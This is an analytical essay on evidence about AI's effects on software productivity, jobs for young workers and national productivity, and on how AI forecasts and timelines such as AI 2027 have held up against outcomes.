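People's refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping when it wasn't.

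*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the product. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

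That comparison does not separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

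Most of the gain came from longer use. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising for months afterwards. The initial gain was 44% in projects begun since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so these results are probably better than most firms could expect. Even so, it spent only $856 per developer on its main coding tool in April 2026. By late August, the median OpenAI researcher was spending that much on coding agents every day and a half.

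### Why the gains shrink before they reach a product

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced AI's effect from writing code to releasing software. They combined public records from the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's data on who used which tools, for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

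| What a developer produces | With AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits led to a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with the weak-link idea that Jones and Tonetti apply to the whole economy. Each stage of software development combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, below even the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

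The effect of such a low elasticity is easy to calculate for one stage. Let *x* be how many times as much material arrives from the previous stage, and let *s* be that material's share of the stage's costs. If people put in the same effort as before, the stage's output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{s}{x^3} + 1 - s\right)^{-1/3}$$

If *s* is one half, 2.8 times as much material raises output by only 24%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. After another stage of the same kind, the 24% gain shrinks to 10%. The real gains shrank more slowly, probably because agents also do part of the work at the later stages.

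Human review did not keep up with the growth in code changes at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewed most of the rest. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, but careless review can leave faults that nobody notices for years.

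Users are another limit. Demirer and colleagues found that four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, have had more new apps since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either many of them are poor or people can't try new apps as fast as developers can now make them.

These findings probably understate what AI has done for software. Many teams release on a fixed schedule, so a count of releases would miss improvements in each one. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, even though it saves them money. In McKinsey's survey this summer, nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

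The effect on releases has also grown with better tools, from an increase of about 10% with autocomplete alone to 30% with all three generations of tools together. Better tools can therefore ease the bottleneck somewhat, though most of the extra code is still never released.

### Company earnings

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as the year before. The share who attributed at least 5% of these earnings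 to AI and called its value significant also stayed at about 6%.

Both the 80% and the 37% are self-reports. The 80% deserves little weight after METR's first trial, and few managers can know what their company would have earned without AI. Competition could also keep earnings flat even if AI worked well. If every accountancy firm saves the same amount on each tax return, they will probably cut their prices, and the benefit will go to their customers. Flat earnings are therefore better evidence that AI has given few firms an advantage than that it has had no effect.

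Nearly three-quarters of the small group with large gains had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the experience of factories with electric motors. However, the group has only 92 respondents, and well-run companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and making money. McKinsey also sells advice on such redesigns.

Employers' forecasts of job cuts have so far been too high. In 2025, 32% of survey respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, but 39% expected it to in the next year.

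### Young workers

The most discussed evidence of job losses comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, and finds no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms in the sample had risen by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

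Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and pay hardly adjusted.

This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and stayed level or rose where people use it to help them with tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace the textbook knowledge new graduates bring than the practical knowledge people gain at work.

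They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their checks give good reason for caution. The next table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after allowing for other differences between the occupations. They ran the comparison on two sets of firms.

| Differences allowed for | Gap, firms present since 2018 | Gap, firms present since 2021 |
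|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

Allowing for education shrinks the gap by half or more, and what remains is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Something other than AI may have made life harder for graduates, who tend to work in exposed jobs. But if AI replaces the knowledge that people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs.

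*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. It uses data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI predicts a fall in junior hiring when considered alone, but people can often do the exposed jobs from home. When the two effects are estimated together, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. A plausible reason for the remote-work effect is that new employees need more training and supervision, which are harder to provide from a distance.

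The timing favours their explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2026) reports separate research which found that the whole increase in relative youth unemployment occurred in fields where remote work is possible.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of working from home in the table above, and it made little difference. They also note that exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just a return to normal. Remote work doesn't easily explain a gap that was still widening in 2026, unless its effects build up slowly. Remote work and AI may both contribute, since a company that has turned a junior job into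 written requests and files has also made it easier to hand to an AI system.

Other studies have mixed results. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Johnston and Makridis found that American sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs up to 2024, while Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. The speed of that fall is a reason to doubt that AI caused it, because hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around a chatbot within a few months. Some of these trends may also have begun before ChatGPT's release.

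Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. It found that large language models had no measurable effect on either, and ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. The data end in 2024, before coding agents were widely used. Gimbel and colleagues likewise found no widespread fall in employment in American jobs exposed to AI.

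Even if AI caused the whole gap among young workers, it would explain a loss of only about 1% of the jobs in ADP's sample, because workers aged 22 to 25 hold fewer than a tenth of them. A loss that size would be an early sign of what Amodei fears, but far from unemployment of 10–20%. Junior hiring at companies that call their staff back to the office is a useful test of whether remote work is to blame. If it is, hiring there should recover even as AI improves.

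### Productivity and growth

Tawil names Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman among the economists who think AI's effects already show up in national statistics. In early 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% annual average of the previous decade.

A rough calculation suggests that AI use can't explain all of that increase. Americans used generative AI for 5.7% of their work hours in August 2025. Most studies of single tasks find productivity gains of 15–50%, according to a review that Demirer and colleagues cite. Gains of that size in 5.7% of hours would raise output by 0.9–2.9%. Spread over the period since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.3 to 1 percentage point a year, less than Brynjolfsson's increase of 1.3 points. If only a sixth of the gain reached final output, as happened between commits and releases, AI would have added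 0.05 to 0.17 points a year. Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.07 falls within that range.

Nobody could pick out such a small effect in a single year's figures. American productivity also jumped in 2009 and 2010, after firms had laid off workers in a recession, even though no comparable technology was spreading. Several years of productivity growth well above 2% would be much more convincing, especially if growth were fastest in the industries that use AI most.

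Total output is also hard to interpret because building a data centre counts as output even if nobody ever uses it. Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. This exaggerates AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and much of the equipment is imported, so statisticians subtract it when they calculate domestic output. Without AI, some of the money and workers would also have gone into other projects. But the figure still shows why strong growth during a building boom is poor evidence that AI is making people more productive, since that growth mainly reflects what investors expect AI to earn later.

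### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation for weak productivity figures. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to train staff, redesign work and write new software. Statisticians count what this costs but mostly don't count the result as output, because nobody sells it. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are investing and too high once the investment pays off. On a graph, it dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

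Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns some of them to reorganise the work around AI, which eventually makes everyone 20% more productive.

| Year | Employees reorganising | Employees producing | Units each produces | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
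| 3 | 5 | 95 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.20 |

In the first two years the company seems to have become 10% less productive, although its staff are working as well as before and building something valuable. Over the next two years its productivity seems to rise by a third, although the real improvement is 20%. Computers followed a similar pattern. The large investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work and developed new skills, as He and colleagues note. Brynjolfsson took the 2025 figures as a sign that the US was leaving the bottom of the curve.

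The J-curve theory is plausible, but in the early years a company that is wasting money on AI looks the same as one that is investing wisely, so weak productivity can't count as evidence for it. The evidence has to come from firms that reorganised early, which should be pulling ahead of similar firms that didn't if the theory is right. McKinsey's high performers are tentative evidence of this, but their share of respondents did not grow between 2025 and 2026.

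### Two interpretations of the same record

Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects to stay small for a long time, while Aschenbrenner expects them to stay small only until AI can take over whole jobs. Both views therefore fit the record since 2022.

Weak links give a clear reason for Aschenbrenner's view, because they hold output back until AI does nearly all of the work. Small effects are therefore unsurprising while AI mostly does parts of jobs. Tawil describes two tests that show the difference between doing part of a job and doing nearly all of it. Expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a human's 83% of the time on tasks that take professionals about seven hours on average. But the best system tested by March 2026 matched human quality on about 4% of freelance projects that take people several days.

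If the long lags are real, gains should go mainly to organisations that have changed how they work, and a new model should make little difference at first. Large gains in finished products soon after firms had only switched to a better model would be strong evidence against this view. The company that He and colleagues studied comes closest to a test of it. Gains there grew with experience and were small in old code, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but developers nearly doubled their output within a year rather than over decades. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of better models. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, its effect appeared as large as those of the real releases.

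The prediction of late and sudden effects is harder to test, because its supporters can explain any year of small effects by saying that AI isn't good enough yet. To make it testable, they would need to name the required ability in advance. One reasonable choice would be completing most multi-day freelance projects reliably and for less than people charge. If AI could do that for two or three years and firms still hired about as many people for the same work and produced about as much, the prediction would have failed. Effects that grew steadily with each generation of models would also count against it, though less heavily. The rise in the effect on releases, from 10% to 30%, looks more like steady growth than a sudden jump, but agents don't yet do whole jobs.

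## How earlier forecasts have fared

Hardly anyone who expects AI to transform society named a date that has already passed, but many narrower forecasts about AI can now be checked. Survey respondents who were asked to predict AI's test scores guessed too low more often than too high. The bold predictions that individuals volunteered, especially about jobs and products, mostly gave dates that were too early.

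### Test scores and competitions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute scored the 38 questions (of 172) whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

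| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group did well, but the specialists did better. Dividing the probability they gave each result by the superforecasters' probability gives a rough measure of how much better. The ratio is 3.7 for the olympiad, and multiplying all four ratios gives about 65. That would be overwhelming evidence only if the questions were unrelated. A single unexpected advance in language models could have raised all four results, so the specialists' real advantage is much smaller. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and energy, the two groups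 were about equally accurate.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, were also too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% when the institute published the forecasts.

The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is based on a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. One reader also pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the five problems GPT-5.2 solved, so it added only two.

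The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon also looks too low, in this case because the trend was faster than panelists assumed. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median and nearly matched the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

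People who follow AI closely have done better at forecasting a single year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, far sooner than most experts did.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
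|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The one overestimate, a forecast of 88% on SWE-bench, may have resulted from flaws in the test rather than from overestimating AI. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that reject correct answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a model that had never seen the problems would struggle to score much above 84%.

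### How the *AI 2027* authors graded themselves

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors made dated predictions in *AI 2027*, and in early 2026 they graded the ones for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. At that pace, an event that the scenario put at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after 32 months, around the end of 2027.

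The 65% depends on how the forecasters scored and averaged their predictions. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the forecasters averaged across categories instead. They also scored their prediction of METR's time horizon in two ways. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. The lower score seems fairer, since the graph is what readers saw.

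AI 2027's other predictions had mixed results. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The forecasters judged most of their descriptions accurate, such as the one of AI agents that look impressive in demonstrations but make absurd mistakes and struggle to find users.

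Their lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the authors explained in a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a lower estimate of the initial speedup, not from slow progress since. The AI Futures Project noted that *AI 2027* came out before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. By November 2026 the authors thought AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that turnaround is probably real, but a swing from furthest behind to ahead within a year shows that nobody can measure the speedup well.

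In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their predictions again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the improvement came from dropping old predictions, including the missed benchmark scores for mid-2025. Dropping them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a record of forecasting skill should include missed predictions. The largest remaining error was about public opinion, since the survey they had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI. They had also expected China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had.

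All of the scenario's authors had median forecasts later than 2027 when they published it, so slower progress doesn't by itself discredit them. They also deserve credit for grading themselves in public, but they chose the predictions, the measures and the averaging method, and an outsider might have chosen differently. Ramez Naam compared the scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and found that the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies.

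Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", has a better reputation. Written in 2021, it described the next five years year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", but lists exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not appear. This isn't an independent verdict either, because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*.

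### Dated claims by individuals

Jessica Taylor collects and grades predictions about AI from posts and interviews. Most of the claims below, and several of the verdicts, come from her *2025 in AI predictions*. The other claims are well-known cases from before 2024.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "Completely obvious" that AI will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Medical schools were still training radiologists in 2024 |
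| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None by then; Tesla opened a small service in 2025 |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False in the sense that matters, in Taylor's view |
| @kimmonismus, 2025 | An improved version of the AI agent Manus "will replace 50% of all white collar jobs" | Six months later | False |
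| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system will solve more than four of a list of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models can "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | True at 50% success on METR's tasks, false at 80% |
| Peter Wildeford, 2025 | "Very likely" that a data centre of at least one gigawatt will be fully running | Mid-2026 | Narrowly missed: Epoch AI put the largest at about 946 megawatts in September |

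Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if hospitals would adopt AI as soon as it was good enough. Driverless cars also show that a system can work without being widely used. Waymo was offering the public driverless rides in part of Phoenix in 2020, the year of Musk's deadline, but the service took years to reach other cities.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was early rather than absurdly wrong. Fourteen months after he made it, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. But Anthropic is among the keenest users of its own product, and he hadn't limited the forecast to his own company. Even if the forecast had been correct, it would have been a poor guide to what software firms produce, because the number of releases has risen much less than the amount of code.

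Taylor found that the predictions she evaluated for 2025 mostly overestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found the opposite, probably because of who made the forecasts. The institute put the same questions to everyone on its panels, whereas people who volunteer striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI, as Taylor notes about her own collection. Her finding is therefore a good reason to discount a confident post about jobs disappearing in six months, but hardly a reason to discount a survey.

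In forecasting AI's effects, even people with very short timelines have underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting point, but tripling the right one would still have produced only about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

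Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar error outside AI. Specialists expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed much more expensive than either group had forecast. Though too pessimistic about mathematics, the same people were too optimistic about industrial plants, which somebody has to finance, license and build. Two technologies are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that moving every date earlier may be a poor way to correct for past errors.

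### How timelines have moved

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have kept an unusually full record of their changes of mind. The next table gives the year by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, as the AI Futures Project reconstructed it.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
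| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Both forecasters then reversed direction in April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland made a similar change, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected an AI system superior to the best human AI researchers in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

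Some of the shift since January happened because the question changed. Since August the group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing development down, and excluding that possibility is enough to make the median date earlier.

Larger groups have also moved their forecasts earlier. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Metaculus has a question about a much weaker standard, "weakly general AI". Lifland forecast 2041 on that question in 2020, and the site's forecasters predicted August 2028 in July 2026.

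Forecasters often revise their dates in the same direction at about the same time. In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said that many others had pushed their dates later over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. (*Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays the remark from the *Guardian*.) By November many forecasters were moving their dates earlier. People who read the same reports and talk to each other tend to change their minds at the same time, so ten new forecasts may contain little more information than one.

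### What a run of revisions implies

A forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction in which she will revise her own probabilities, on average. If she expects next year's evidence to make her more confident, she should be more confident already. Her probability today should equal the average of those she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

$$P_{\text{now}} = E[P_{\text{later}}]$$

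Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance. She thinks there is an 80% chance of an uneventful year, which would lower her figure to 45%, and a 20% chance of a breakthrough, which would raise it to 70%. The average is still 50% (0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 70), so she is being consistent even though she will lower her figure in most years. A few small revisions in one direction don't show that she has made an error, but a long run of large ones suggests she is adjusting to the evidence too slowly.

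Unlike a probability, a median date can move later just because time passes. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving every year, the median would always be six or seven years away, and would move a year later with each year in which AGI failed to arrive. A forecaster whose date moves later by no more than a year per year can therefore be consistent, though people sometimes mock such forecasters. The passage of time can't explain a date that keeps getting earlier.

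By this test, Lifland was too slow between 2021 and April 2025. He revised his median five times, always to an earlier date, moving it by 29 years in about four years. One reason he gives is that in 2021 he assumed people who work on AI safety lean toward short timelines, so he discounted their views. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts show the same pattern on a smaller scale, but three surveys are few, and one large surprise, such as ChatGPT, could account for both changes.

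Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2025, by contrast, have moved in both directions. His median for AGI moved about two and a half years later in nine months, much more than passing time explains, and then his forecasts moved earlier again. One would expect this from a forecaster without a consistent bias. But a median that can move by more than two years within a year is too unstable for plans that depend on it being accurate to the nearest year.

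The November revision rests largely on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was also surprised by how large the speed-up was. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

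The surprise may be smaller than it looks. METR estimates the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, if AI were responsible for the same share, its own contribution would be a little over 1.2 times, which is what Greenblatt expected. Outsiders can't check which end is closer to the truth because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

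Mowshowitz thinks many of the forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting. Tadepalli (2026) makes the better objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from excellent AI researchers to AI that outperforms experts in every field. METR's report has no evidence about that step, so it is a good reason to expect automated AI research sooner but a much weaker reason to expect the automation of all white-collar work sooner.

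### How far a good record carries

The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to identify the people who had forecast AI best so far and learn what they expected in the long run. It failed because participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same for accuracy as those who expected them later.

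*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* represent the two most prominent rival camps, but they disagree little about the near future. In July 2025, writers from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for short-term predictions on which they strongly differed, and were surprised to find none. They later agreed in Asterisk that by 2027 or 2028 AI could match expert humans on nearly all existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on that test in September 2026, though only with extra software. Because both camps expected high scores, this result doesn't show whether radical change will come within a decade, as *AI 2027* expects, or take several decades, as *AI as Normal Technology* expects.

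The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The team dropped that view within about a year, but Narayanan and Kapoor still hold it, so this is one of the few joint predictions that could soon provide evidence against one side.

The record is also limited to the questions that organisers chose to ask. About half of the AI Digest survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, because its organisers wanted to track a future like the one in *AI 2027*. Forecasters might have done much worse on questions about hospitals or schools. Test scores are popular partly because they are easy to check. Epoch AI suggests that the survey's respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

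In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it didn't clearly beat the algorithm either. Extending the trend is therefore a sensible starting point for forecasting next year's benchmark scores. This method can't forecast a transformation of society, because the only comparable cases are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and two events thousands of years apart aren't enough to establish a trend.

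The tournament's next large batch of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

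## How to weigh conflicting expert views

People who forecast AI well in the short run hold very different views about the long run, so readers can't use past accuracy to pick one camp to believe. They have to decide how much each expert's opinion should count, and on which questions.

### Who knows most about each step

People at AI companies use new systems months before anyone else and know how much compute the next training run will get, so their views on whether models will be much better in a year should get more weight than an economist's. Their views on how quickly hospitals will adopt those models should get much less. Economists have studied how earlier technologies spread and affected output, but few can tell whether a training method is about to stop working. Superforecasters are good with base rates, which are how often similar things have happened before. Base rates help a lot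 in predicting whether a legislature will pass a bill on time, but very little in predicting a third industrial-scale revolution, because there have been only two so far.

Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. They cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. Knowledge of AI seems to help with narrower questions. When the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, while those of machine-learning researchers had improved.

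A reader can split a forecast into steps and use estimates from the experts who know each step best. Suppose AI researchers give AGI by 2032 a 50% chance, and economists think that AGI, once it exists, would have a 20% chance of transforming the economy within five years. Together, these figures imply a 10% chance that both happen. An economist who accepts the 20% figure but gives AGI by 2032 only a 10% chance might put the combined chance at 2%. Her 20% estimate deserves more weight than her 10% estimate because her expertise is in economics rather than AI.

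Trusting each group on the steps it knows best works only if both groups have the same kind of AGI in mind. It also fails for any step that nobody knows well. For example, no one has seen automated AI researchers turn into systems that outperform experts in every field, so arguments about that step should count for much more than credentials.

### Money, habit and reputation

An AI company can raise money more easily if investors expect AGI soon, and its spending then makes AGI seem close. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most often make the boldest forecasts, so spending and forecasts aren't independent evidence. A company may also spend heavily because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it doubts that AGI is near.

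Money can affect tests as well as forecasts. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This is a good reason to want results on problems that no AI company has seen, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's models are bad at mathematics.

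AI researchers would probably lean toward early dates even if nobody paid them, because people who think AI will soon matter enormously are more likely to go into the field. The same goes for AI safety organisations.

Sceptics have biases too. Economists in rich countries have spent their careers studying economies that grow by about 2% a year, so a forecast of 30% growth strikes them as absurd before they have looked at the argument. Superforecasters have often done well by betting that little will change. Marcus has built much of his reputation on criticising the methods behind today's AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor announced in AI as Normal Technology that they were expanding the essay into a book for publication in 2027. An abrupt transformation that year would be awkward for all three, just as a quiet decade would be for Kokotajlo.

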